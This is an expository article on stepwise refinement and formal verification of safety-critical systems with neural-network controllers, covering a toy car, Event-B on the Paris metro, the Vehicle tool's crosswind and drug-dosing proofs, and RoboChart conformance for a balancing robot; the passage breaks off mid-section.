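# Stepwise refinement and the safety of systems with learned components

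## What stepwise refinement proves and where a learned component fits

Stepwise refinement is a method of developing software and control systems together with a proof that they are correct. Developers start from a specification, which states precisely what behaviour is permitted but may leave many choices open. They replace it with a series of more concrete descriptions, ending with one a machine can run. At each step they prove that the new description permits nothing the previous one excluded, so any safety property they proved of the specification also holds of the finished system. Builders of automatic metros have used the method for safety-critical software since the 1990s.

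A neural network is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a developer's stepwise refinement. Cars, aircraft and robots now contain such components, and researchers have looked for ways to include them in refinement proofs. Their options depend on what a refinement proof requires of any component, learned or hand-written.

### A toy car and its specification

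Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the ideas with a very simple model of a car. The car moves along a straight line, and its position p, in metres, must stay positive, as if there were a wall at zero. A controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, at least once every T seconds. A negative velocity moves the car towards the wall.

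The controller's specification permits any velocity v for which p + Tv is positive. The car holds its velocity until the next decision, at most T seconds later, so a car heading for the wall gets no closer to it than p + Tv. With p = 10 m and T = 1 s, every velocity above −10 m/s is allowed. At −8 m/s the car ends the second 2 m short of the wall, and at −12 m/s it could end 2 m beyond it. Such a specification is a control envelope, an abstract controller that permits every action proved safe in a given state without choosing among them.

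The proof that the envelope is safe rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. Here the invariant is p > 0. Suppose it holds when the controller picks a permitted v. After t seconds, with t no larger than T, the car is at p + vt. If v is zero or positive, that is at least p. If v is negative, it is at least p + Tv. Both are positive, so the invariant survives the cycle, and by induction it survives any number of cycles. Prebet and colleagues write the result as

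T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0

where "ctrl" is the envelope, "plant" is the motion of the car, the star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the condition after them holds at the end of every possible run. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, can check the proof. It covers trips of any length, but it relies on the environment model, the mathematical description of the world. A real car that takes half a second to change speed falls outside it.

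### Refinement as inclusion of behaviours

The envelope is not a controller because it does not determine a specific velocity. Refinement relates the envelope to a controller. *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms* (Lamport, 1996) treats a specification as a set of behaviours, each a sequence of states. A lower-level specification implements a higher-level one if every behaviour in the lower-level set also belongs to the higher-level set. In logical terms, the lower-level formula implies the higher-level one.

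Lamport's example is a clock that shows only hours and then gains a minute display. The new clock should implement the old specification, because the hours still advance correctly. But if the old specification requires the hour to change at every step, the new clock violates it, since the hour stays the same in fifty-nine of every sixty steps. Lamport therefore has every specification allow steps that leave its variables unchanged. Otherwise, no implementation could do internal work between two visible events.

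The two descriptions may also store their states differently. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, studied functions that translate each concrete state into an abstract one, so that concrete steps become abstract steps. If a car controller counts in millimetres and the envelope uses metres, the function divides by a thousand.

For the toy car, a controller refines the envelope if, in every state with p > 0, it chooses a velocity the envelope permits. At 10 m, the envelope permits −8 m/s but not −12 m/s. A controller that always chooses −8 m/s does not refine the envelope, because a car starting at 10 m reaches 2 m after one second and then drives into the wall. The rule v = −0.8p/T does refine it. This rule also gives −8 m/s at 10 m, but it slows the car as the wall gets nearer, and p + Tv = 0.2p, which is positive whenever p is.

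Safety carries over from the abstract system to the concrete one because every behaviour of the concrete system is also a behaviour of the abstract system. A safety property is a requirement that "something bad never happens", and *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) links it to the bad prefix, a finite opening stretch of behaviour that already contains the violation. If the concrete system had a behaviour with a bad prefix, the abstract system would have it too. The abstract system has already been proved to have no such behaviour, so the concrete system has none either.

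Liveness, the counterpart of safety, requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) restates the result that every property of single behaviours combines a safety part and a liveness part. Inclusion also preserves liveness, but only where the specification requires it, and the toy car's envelope requires none. A controller that always chooses zero therefore refines the envelope. Lamport's clock has the same gap. Once its specification allows steps that change nothing, it also allows the clock to stop, so he has to add a separate condition that the clock keeps advancing. Refinement can also lose properties of whole sets of behaviours, including some forms of confidentiality, as *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) explains.

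### Refining one operation and leaving the rest alone

Developers usually specify a single operation with a precondition, which must hold beforehand, and a postcondition, which the operation must establish. A refinement may weaken the precondition, so that the operation works from more starting states, and may strengthen the postcondition, so that it allows fewer results.

*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) gives an example of a refinement that both removes a choice and adds a guarantee. An abstract program may halve a number x if 2 divides it and may divide x by 3 if 3 divides it. From 6 it can reach 3 or 2. From 7 it guarantees nothing, not even that it will terminate. A concrete program halves even numbers and divides all others by 3, discarding any remainder, so it always reaches 3 from 6 and 2 from 7. The concrete program is an acceptable replacement because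 the abstract program allowed 3 as a result from 6 and allowed any behavior from 7.

The exact definition of refinement uses the weakest precondition wp(P, R), the condition describing all starting states from which program P is certain to finish with R true. Program Q refines P if wp(P, R) implies wp(Q, R) for every condition R, which means that Q achieves anything a user could rely on P to achieve.

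They use this definition to prove that if a program contains the fragment P, and Q refines P, then replacing P with Q refines the whole program. The whole method depends on this theorem, which lets developers work on one fragment without redoing the proof of the rest. In *Refinement Calculus*, Back and von Wright (1997) describe development as a chain S₀ ⊑ S₁ ⊑ … ⊑ Sₙ, where ⊑ means "is refined by". Refinement is transitive, so the final program refines the original specification and preserves its correctness.

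A chain for the toy car could have four members:

- S₀ permits any motion that keeps p positive.
- S₁ is the envelope p + Tv > 0.
- S₂ permits only velocities between −0.9p/T and zero.
- S₃ is the rule v = −0.8p/T.

Only the step from S₀ to S₁ needs any reasoning about motion. The later steps are comparisons between ranges of numbers.

Under this definition, even a specification that no outcome can satisfy refines every specification, because it allows no outcome that could violate them. Morgan and colleagues call such a specification a miracle, and no computer can execute it. *Theory of Programs* (2015) therefore reserves the word "implementation" for a refinement that is also feasible. The toy car does not have this problem because zero is a permitted velocity wherever p is positive.

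### From the refinement calculus to Event-B and the Paris metro

Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth proposed stepwise refinement as a programming method before it had a full logical foundation. Ralph-Johan Back supplied one in his 1978 doctoral thesis, which treated specifications as program statements and made refinement a formal relation between them. According to Back and von Wright, few researchers took notice until Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris began publishing on the subject in 1987 and 1988. Morgan's group at Oxford wanted a way to derive programs from specifications in Z, a notation that originated with Jean-Raymond Abrial. Abrial also created the B method, which takes software from specification to code, and its successor Event-B, which from the mid-1990s extended the approach to whole systems, including equipment and procedures.

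*pyeb* (Cataño, 2025) describes the parts of an Event-B model. A "machine" has variables, invariants and events. Each event has a guard, which states when it can occur, and an action, which changes the variables. A refined machine adds detail, and the tools turn the claim that it is a refinement into a list of small theorems called proof obligations. The table applies the main obligations to a version of the toy car in which one event picks the velocity and another moves the car forward in short jumps.

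| Obligation | What the developer proves | In the toy car |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | The starting values satisfy the invariant | The car starts at p > 0 |
| Invariant preservation | Every event keeps the invariant true | p stays positive when the velocity changes and while the car moves |
| Feasibility | An action that leaves a choice open has at least one possible result | v = 0 is always available |
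| Guard strengthening | A concrete event occurs only where the abstract event could | A controller that decides every T/2 seconds stays within the limit of T |
| Simulation | The concrete action has an effect that the abstract action allows | v = −0.8p/T satisfies p + Tv > 0 |
| Variant | Events that must come to an end decrease some quantity | Not needed, since the car may drive on indefinitely |

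Refinement weakens preconditions but strengthens guards because the two have different roles. A precondition is a duty of the operation's caller, so a good replacement requires less. A guard controls whether an event can happen, so strengthening it removes behaviours, which is always allowed. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rodin, the usual tool for Event-B, proves most obligations automatically and leaves some to its users.

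The best-known industrial result comes from line 14 of the Paris metro, which has run without drivers since October 1998. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the software's developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B models and translated them into 86,000 lines of Ada code. After the proof was complete, nobody found a bug in the software during validation, on-site testing or two decades of operation. According to *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024), Alstom also develops its train control system with B and has sold the system to around 100 metro lines.

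Lecomte and colleagues describe the work such proofs take for a typical automatic train pilot, whose main safety task is to trigger the emergency brake when the train goes too fast. Its B project generates 23,000 proof obligations. The prover proves 83% of them automatically, and engineers have to guide the proofs of the remaining nearly 4,000. Lecomte and colleagues work for ClearSy, which maintains the main B tool, so their account is not neutral. But they state explicitly that proved software does not make a train safe by itself, because the hardware can fail and the system-level specification has to be sound.

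### Contracts and the assume-guarantee rule

Most parts of a system behave properly only if their surroundings do. *Composing Specifications*, by Abadi and Lamport, mentions a circuit whose behavior is unpredictable when its input line carries a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. A contract states this dependence explicitly by pairing an assumption about a part's surroundings with a guarantee about the part's behavior when the assumption holds.

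*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) defines a contract as a pair (D, Ω), where D is the set of inputs that a part may expect and Ω is the set of acceptable input–output pairs. A part satisfies the contract if, for every input in D, each output it can produce forms a pair in Ω. As with operations, a refined contract assumes less and guarantees more. The contract (D₁, Ω₁) refines (D₂, Ω₂) if D₁ contains D₂ and if, for inputs in D₂, every pair in Ω₁ is also in Ω₂. Any part that satisfies the refined contract therefore also satisfies the original.

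Suppose the toy car has a position sensor with a reading q. The sensor's contract could assume a temperature between 0 and 40 °C and guarantee that q lies within 0.5 m of p. A sensor that works from −20 to 60 °C with an error of at most 0.2 m has a contract that refines this one. The controller now receives q instead of p, so it must leave a margin by choosing v such that q + Tv is greater than 0.5. Because p is at least q − 0.5, p + Tv is still positive.

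Assume-guarantee reasoning turns this into a general rule:

1. Part 1, together with any surroundings that satisfy assumption A, meets property P.
2. Part 2 refines A.
3. Therefore part 1 and part 2 together meet P.

In the example, part 1 is the controller with the car, A is the condition that the reading is within 0.5 m, part 2 is the sensor at a permitted temperature, and P is that p stays positive. The rule follows from the replacement theorem, by which part 1 with part 2 refines part 1 with A. P then carries over by inclusion. *The Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (Preoteasa, Dragomir and Tripakis, 2018) covers systems that interact continuously with their surroundings, where refining the parts also refines the composition.

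Two parts may also rely on each other. The controller relies on the car still being at a positive position, and the car stays there only if the controller chose well. This reasoning is not circular, because each cycle relies only on what the previous cycle established, and the first cycle relies on the starting position.

A contract guarantees nothing when its assumption does not hold. Preoteasa and colleagues illustrate this with a component that must return the square root of x whenever x is not negative. Given −1, the component may return any number and still satisfy its contract.

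### What a network is and what a verifier can prove about it

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, built from many copies of a simple unit. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed function. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time to make the outputs score better on examples or in simulation.

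A small network could drive the toy car with T = 1 s. It has two units, h₁ = max(0, p) and h₂ = max(0, p − 20), and its output is v = −0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂. Up to 20 m, the second unit outputs 0, so the network follows the safe rule v = −0.8p. If the developers tested it only at those distances, it would pass every test.

A network verifier is a program that either proves a stated relation between a network's inputs and outputs or finds a counterexample. Here, as Prebet and colleagues set it out, the relation is that p > 0 (the invariant) implies p + Tv > 0 (the envelope). A verifier can check each combination of active and inactive units separately, since the network is a linear formula within each one. Between 0 and 20 m, p + v equals 0.2p, which is positive. Above 20 m, p + v equals 12 − 0.4p, which is positive only below 30 m. The verifier would therefore return a counterexample such as p =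 40 m, where the network outputs −44 m/s and the car can end 4 m past the wall.

Two units allow at most four combinations, but each further unit can double the number, which limits the size of network a verifier can handle. The condition can also be an obstacle. Prebet and colleagues point out that realistic envelopes usually contain nonlinear arithmetic and complicated logical structure, which classical network verifiers do not support.

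### Three ways to admit a network into the proof

The hand-written rule v = −0.8p/T was derived in steps from S₀ to S₃, with a reason for each step. Training produces the weights −0.8 and −0.6 without such a derivation, so nothing corresponds to S₂, and a single unit inside the network has no specification of its own that a developer could refine. The replacement theorem is therefore useful only for the network as a whole, where it applies because refinement compares behaviours regardless of how they arose. A refinement proof can include the network as one undivided part, and there are three ways to address whether that part meets its specification.

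Developers can prove that the network satisfies its contract. If a verifier confirms that every output lies inside the envelope, the network refines the envelope, so the existing safety proof covers it and no check is needed during operation. The toy network fails this verification, but instead of retraining it, its developers can narrow the assumption to positions between 0 and 30 m, where the network is safe, and then show that the car never leaves that range. It never does, because the network always chooses a negative velocity there, so a car that starts below 30 m stays below 30 m.

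The alternative is to enclose the network in a runtime check. A method called ModelPlex derives the check from the proved envelope. For the toy car, the decision must leave p unchanged, reset the clock and set v so that p + Tv > 0. At 40 m the network outputs −44 m/s, the monitor rejects it, and a fallback controller, simple enough to verify by hand, sets the velocity to zero. Where a network assigns probabilities to several actions, a shield can instead pick the most probable action that the envelope permits. In both cases the enclosed part refines the envelope whatever the network outputs, so no proof about the weights is needed. The proof depends on the monitor's code, on accurate measurements and, if the monitor uses a fallback, on that fallback being safe at every moment. Prebet and colleagues recommend verifying the network itself in applications with no obvious fallback.

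Some networks can be neither verified nor monitored against their contract. If the toy car estimated its position from camera images, the contract could still require a reading within 0.5 m of p. But no one has a formula that connects the pixels of an image to the true position, so a verifier has no relation to check, and a monitor has no true position to compare the reading with. Developers can then only assume that the network complies and support the assumption with tests. The assume-guarantee rule remains valid, but it proves only that the car stays clear of the wall if every reading is accurate enough. Ten thousand correct readings make that condition plausible for similar images, but they don't establish how the network will handle different ones.

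## A car in crosswind and a medical device: joining a network proof to a system proof

A network verifier can prove that a network meets its contract, but it has no model of the car or the road. Developers usually prove properties of the car in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof a person has written, and then have to join the two results. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, do this with Vehicle, a small language for stating what a network must do. They apply it to a car in a crosswind and a medical device that doses an antibiotic.

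They write the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is the physical world. To show that the system has a safety property Φ, they choose a condition ψ on the network and prove

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

The verifier proves ψ(N). The theorem prover proves that the system is safe with any function f that satisfies ψ, and this proof does not refer to the network's weights. This is the assume-guarantee rule with ψ as the assumption and the network as the part that refines it. If the developers replace the network, they only have to repeat the verifier's check.

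### The crosswind problem

The car comes from *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program* (Boyer, Green and Moore, 1990), which gave it a hand-written controller. The car drives along a straight road of width 6, so it stays on the road if it is at most 3 from the centre line. A crosswind pushes it sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. In the newer version, a sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The controller receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

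Each step updates four quantities:

- new wind = wind + shift
- new position = position + velocity + new wind
- new reading = new position + sensor error
- new velocity = velocity + controller(new reading, old reading)

The condition ψ requires |controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| to be less than 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25. The difference x₀ − x₁ is the distance the car seems to have moved in the last step. Without a correction or a change in the wind, it would move that far again and reach 2x₀ − x₁. Adding the controller's output gives the corrected position, which ψ keeps within 1.25 of the centre line.

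To see why this is enough, let y₀ and y₁ be the car's true current and previous positions, e₀ and e₁ the errors in the two readings, N the controller's output and d the next shift in the wind. In the last step the car moved by y₀ − y₁, which equals its old velocity plus the current wind. In the next step the controller adds N to this movement and the wind adds d:

next position = y₀ + (y₀ − y₁) + N + d = 2y₀ − y₁ + N + d

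Since y₀ = x₀ − e₀ and y₁ = x₁ − e₁, this becomes

next position = (N + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e₀ + e₁ + d

The bracket is smaller than 1.25 in size, 2e₀ is at most 0.5, e₁ is at most 0.25 and d is at most 1. These bounds add up to 3, so the car stays on the road.

The argument uses ψ, which applies only when both readings are within 3.25 of the centre line. If the last two positions were on the road, the readings are within that range, because the sensor's error is at most 0.25. The car starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways velocity, and the first shift in the wind moves it by at most 1, so the first two positions are on the road. Whenever two consecutive positions are on the road, the next one is too. By induction, the car never leaves the road.

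The limit of 1.25 cannot be any looser. Suppose the readings are x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 1, so that ψ permits any output between −4.25 and −1.75, and the controller chooses a value just inside the upper limit. Suppose also that both readings are off by the maximum error of 0.25, so the car is really at 2.25 and was previously at 0.75. The car was moving by 1.5 per step. The controller changes this to about −0.25, and a wind shift of 1 raises it to about 0.75. The car ends up just short of 3, the edge of the road. If the sensor error could reach 0.3, the developers would have to tighten the limit to 1.1.

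Other tools verify a network and its surroundings together by computing which states the system can reach. According to Daggitt and colleagues, such tools usually cover only a bounded period, rarely more than a few hundred time steps. The induction covers any number of time steps, but a person has to find ψ.

The crosswind problem does not need a network, because the formula N = x₁ − 2x₀ satisfies ψ with the whole margin to spare. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used a network with over 20,000 nodes, which they called "complete overkill". They wanted to show that the method scales, since earlier proofs of this kind inside theorem provers had used networks of 10 or 20 nodes. The verifier took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

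The proof for the neural version also establishes less than the original proof. Boyer, Green and Moore proved that if the wind stays constant for at least four steps, the car returns to the centre line and remains there (the documentation for the Imandra theorem prover reproduces this theorem). ψ does not imply this. A network whose output always makes N + 2x₀ − x₁ equal to 1 satisfies ψ, but in a steady wind with a perfect sensor it keeps the car 1 unit away from the centre line forever.

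### Why a link on paper is not enough

Developers need ψ in training, in the verifier and in the theorem prover. Each tool has its own input format, so they would normally write ψ three times and judge for themselves whether the versions agree. Teuber and colleagues joined their network and system proofs by hand this way. Daggitt and colleagues object that no machine then checks whether the property proved of the network is the one the system proof assumes.

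The versions can look very different, as Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, explain. Networks learn best from inputs on a standard scale, so the crosswind network receives each reading x as z = (x + 4)/8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 into the range from 0 to 1. In these units, ψ requires

2.75 < N + 16z₀ − 8z₁ < 5.25 whenever z₀ and z₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625

An expert on cars would not recognise this as a statement about staying on a road. If the network had thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of an image, nobody could check the conversion by reading it. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the two forms.

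One intermediate step in the 2022 paper gives the permitted range of a reading as 3.25 ≤ p ≤ −3.25. No number satisfies this, so a verifier given that range would find no counterexample for any network. It appears to be a misprint, since the paper gives the range correctly elsewhere, but someone copying ψ between tools could make the same mistake, and verification would still succeed.

### One specification, three translations

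In Vehicle, developers write ψ once, in ordinary units such as metres, together with the function that rescales the inputs. The compiler produces the other versions of ψ.

For training, Vehicle turns ψ into a loss function, a number that training tries to reduce. A true-or-false result doesn't indicate how to adjust the network's weights, so the loss measures how false ψ is. For the crosswind network, the loss can be the amount by which |N + 2x₀ − x₁| exceeds 1.25, calculated for sampled pairs of readings. If the excess is 0.4 for one pair, training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

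To check the network, the compiler negates ψ, because the verifier Marabou searches for inputs that satisfy a set of linear conditions. There are two ways to violate ψ, so Marabou receives two queries, both converted to the network's units. One covers permitted readings with N + 2x₀ − x₁ ≥ 1.25, and the other covers those with N + 2x₀ − x₁ ≤ −1.25. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies ψ. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to metres so that developers can understand it. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, and Vehicle rejects a specification with nonlinear ones and reports which part caused the problem.

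For the theorem prover, the compiler writes a file that declares the network as a function with unknown contents and states ψ as a fact about it. The system proof can then use ψ like any other fact. Vehicle also stores the verification result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

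The 2024 version of Vehicle exported only to the theorem prover Agda. Daggitt and colleagues have since added support for three more provers and proved the crosswind theorem in all four.

| Prover | Form in which it receives ψ | Numbers it uses | Detects a changed network file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | A postulate, backed by a call to Vehicle | Rationals | Yes |
| Rocq | An axiom | Reals | Yes |
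| Isabelle/HOL | A named assumption | Reals | No |
| Imandra | An axiom | Reals | No |

A prover accepts an axiom without proof, so a false axiom can make it accept false theorems. Isabelle/HOL's version is more cautious because ψ remains a visible condition of every theorem that relies on ψ. Adding a prover takes fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code plus a supporting library, compared with about 64,000 lines for Vehicle's connections to training and verification tools.

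### The medical device

The second case study is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. The concentration of the drug in the blood changes continuously, whereas the car moves in discrete steps. The device's network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight), two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output, the next dose. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe.

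Daggitt and colleagues use a standard model that treats the body as a single volume of blood, V. The drug enters the blood at a rate kₐ and leaves it at a rate kₑ. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

to the concentration. This contribution rises while the body absorbs the drug, peaks at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses so far.

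The condition ψ requires the current concentration plus the peak contribution of the new dose to be at most C_safe. The example in the paper's appendix sets kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30. A dose then peaks after about 0.25 time units, when it adds about 0.0415 to the concentration for each unit given. If the concentration is 20, the network may give at most about 240 units.

The system proof is by induction on the number of doses. It assumes that doses are at least t* apart, and the interval in the example is 2, far longer than needed. Every earlier dose has therefore passed its peak when the next one arrives. From then on, the contribution of the earlier doses only falls, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak. Their sum is therefore at most the quantity that ψ bounds, so the concentration stays below the limit at all times, for any number of doses.

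Marabou accepts only linear conditions with rational numbers, so it cannot take the exponentials directly. Vehicle gives it rational bounds instead, such as 0.4149 and 0.415 for e^(−kₑt*), and a library in Rocq proves that the exact value lies between them. Rocq also handles the condition on the dosing interval, because t* may be irrational.

The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries. Daggitt and colleagues also had to write a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input, and prove a new result about the derivative of the larger of two functions. Both are now part of Rocq's mathematical libraries. They believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time.

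The device proof is much more limited as a medical result. It assumes that the device's value for the drug concentration is exact, whereas the crosswind proof allows for sensor error. ψ covers only patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kg and have a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, so it excludes a patient with a fever of 40.5 °C. Daggitt and colleagues trained this network to show that some network can satisfy ψ. ψ doesn't require a minimum effective dose, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would also satisfy it.

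The two proofs also don't fit together exactly. Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, so the developers adapted ψ. In the Rocq file printed in the appendix, a patient within 1% of the limit must receive a dose above zero but below 0.001. At exactly the limit, such a dose could raise the concentration by about 0.00004, whereas the safety theorem's condition allows no increase. The amount has no medical significance, but the property checked still differs from the property assumed, which is the kind of mismatch the tool was built to prevent.

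### What remains trusted

The theorem prover accepts ψ because Vehicle reports that Marabou verified it. If Marabou is wrong, the system theorem may not hold for the real network. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed with *SoundnessBench* that verifiers can make this kind of error. They trained 26 small networks and planted 206 counterexamples that strong automated searches could not find. Three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly reported that networks satisfied properties the planted counterexamples violate. The errors in the first two came from a shared library that silently assumed two settings of an averaging layer were always equal.

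The 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though it could not process all the networks. None of the tools gave a false answer on the plain fully connected ReLU networks, and the medical device uses a network of this kind, so the risk to that proof is probably small. However, the test found bugs only where it had planted counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) has since included a version of the benchmark in which every property is false.

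A verifier could instead supply a proof that the theorem prover checks for itself. Marabou can produce one, but according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the proof can grow exponentially with the number of units. Daggitt and colleagues plan to add such proofs to Vehicle.

The system proof also depends on the compiler's translation into theorem provers being correct. For the 2024 version, Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations into loss functions and verifier queries are sound, but they did not formalise this one. The 2026 paper gives a short written proof for the central part of it, and the proof assumes that the compiler's type checker works correctly. The connection therefore still depends on a pen-and-paper argument, like the one it replaced, but a single argument about the compiler now covers every project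 that uses it. In the 2022 version, a user could also edit the statement of ψ in the exported Agda file without Vehicle detecting the change.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for this trust by defining the network inside the theorem prover Lean. The same definition serves both to run the network and to check the results of outside verifiers, so there is no separate translation that could introduce unnoticed errors. The fast graphics-processor code that runs large networks is still outside the proof. Daggitt and colleagues doubt that realistic networks can be represented in a theorem prover at all. PyTorch, the most common training library, has about 3,500 operations, and the earlier attempts they cite supported three. TorchLean supports many more, including those used in language models, but still covers only part of PyTorch.

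The system proof relies on the equations whichever tools are used. The crosswind model lets the controller change the car's sideways velocity by any amount instantly, which no real car can do. It also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario, and a more realistic model would need a new system proof and probably a different ψ.

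### Whether training is a refinement step

Vehicle uses ψ to train a network as well as to verify it, which resembles stepwise refinement. But a refinement step requires a proof, and training doesn't provide one because it reduces the loss at sampled inputs, while ψ covers every input in a continuous range. Daggitt and colleagues write that such training "does not guarantee" that the network satisfies the specification, and that achieving such a guarantee is an open problem.

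Testing samples from a range can miss a violation elsewhere in it. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to hide violations, and these networks passed attacks with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 search steps each, although every network had a known counterexample. Violations in ordinary networks may be easier to find, but the result shows that even an intensive search for errors cannot replace a proof.

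The refinement step is the verifier's check that N satisfies ψ. Training only finds a candidate network to check, much as a programmer might guess the rule v = −0.8p/T for the toy car before proving it safe. The two case studies support this view, since both networks have the same kind of proof even though only the medical one was trained with Vehicle's loss function.

Training towards ψ still helps in practice, because networks often fail to learn such a condition from data alone, and a failed check proves nothing useful about the system. But when the check fails, developers cannot trace the fault to a particular step, which they could do in a chain of refinements. They have a counterexample and can retrain, with no assurance that the next network will pass.

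## A two-wheeled robot: replacing a hand-written controller with a network

For the crosswind car and the medical device, someone had to find a condition ψ that the network should satisfy. If a robot already has a hand-written controller, developers can use it as the specification and prove that a network behaves almost identically. The RoboStar group at the University of York has developed this approach for a robot that balances on two wheels like a Segway. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) defined what "almost identically" means. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) generalised the definition and applied it to a very small network.

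### The robot and its angle controller

The group models robots in RoboChart, a diagram language for control software. Every RoboChart diagram has a precise mathematical meaning, so developers can prove that one model refines another. The language covers only the software and represents the robot's hardware as a list of incoming sensor readings and outgoing commands.

*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) describes the robot's software. Sensors measure the robot's tilt, its rates of rotation and the speed of each wheel. Three small controllers use these readings to correct the tilt, the speed and the rotation. The software adds their outputs to set each motor's speed, but subtracts the rotation output for the left wheel. If the robot tilts too far to recover, the software stops both motors.

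The angle controller calculates

output = P × tilt + D × rate of tilt

where P and D are constants. In the original model, this calculation was an operation inside a larger state machine. Attala moved it into a controller of its own and found that the old and new models refine each other, so they behave identically. A network with the same two inputs and one output could then replace the controller without any change to the state machines.

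The network has one hidden node and one output node. With the weights in Attala's thesis, it calculates

h = max(0, 1.228x₁ + 0.133x₂ + 0.125)

y = max(0, 0.745h − 0.108)

where x₁ is the tilt and x₂ its rate, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum inside h is always positive for such inputs, so the whole network reduces to max(0, 0.915x₁ + 0.099x₂ − 0.014). This is nearly the same formula as the hand-written one. Nobody would need a network for this task, but it makes a convenient first example.

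### A network as communicating processes

RoboChart's mathematical meaning comes from process algebra, a notation for components that run at the same time and exchange messages. A process specifies which messages a component can send or accept, and in what order. Two processes in parallel run independently, except that a message they share occurs only when both are ready for it.

Attala and colleagues translate each node of the network into a process that accepts a value over each incoming connection, calculates the node's output and sends it to the next layer. The nodes of a layer run in parallel, and so do the layers. The translation hides the messages between layers, so the rest of the software can observe only the network's inputs and outputs.

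With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, the hidden node sends 0.766 and the output node sends 0.463. After hiding, only 0.5, 0.2 and 0.463 remain visible.

Nodes in a large layer could send their results in many orders. Attala used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, to confirm for various network sizes that the order does not affect the output. The later proofs therefore use a simpler model in which the nodes take turns.

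This translation gives the network the same kind of meaning as a state machine, so developers can compare the two. The group calls the network a "white-box" component because the model contains all the network's weights. But the translation describes only what training produced, so refinement still applies only to the network as a whole.

### Loosening the specification

The hand-written controller permits exactly one output for each pair of inputs, so a network refines it only if it produces that output for every pair. No choice of P and D makes Attala's network do this, because its formula contains the extra constant −0.014.

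Rounding can hide this problem. Model checkers cannot handle real numbers, so Attala and colleagues first compared the controller with a discretised network, whose values come from a small finite set. The controller and the discretised network refined each other, but the comparison over the real numbers required a weaker relation than refinement.

That relation is conformance within ε. It loosens the specification first and then requires ordinary refinement. For a controller C, let Approx(ε, C) be a controller that may send any value within ε of one that C may send. A network N conforms to C within ε if

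Approx(ε, C) ⊑ N

The tolerance applies only to the values on chosen output channels. The inputs, the order of messages and the number of outputs must still match exactly. A network that occasionally sent no output would not conform, however large ε was.

Conformance also combines with exact refinement. If C refines a more abstract specification S, and N conforms to C within ε, then N also conforms to S within ε. Developers can therefore restructure a model through exact steps, as Attala did with the angle controller, and introduce the network at the end, without the exact steps adding to the error.

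### From conformance to a bound on outputs

Proving conformance directly from its definition would require reasoning about sequences of messages. In 2025, Attala and colleagues proved two theorems that avoid this. Under the first, the network conforms within ε if, for every input, its output differs by at most ε from every value the controller permits. Checking one cycle is enough because neither component keeps any state between cycles.

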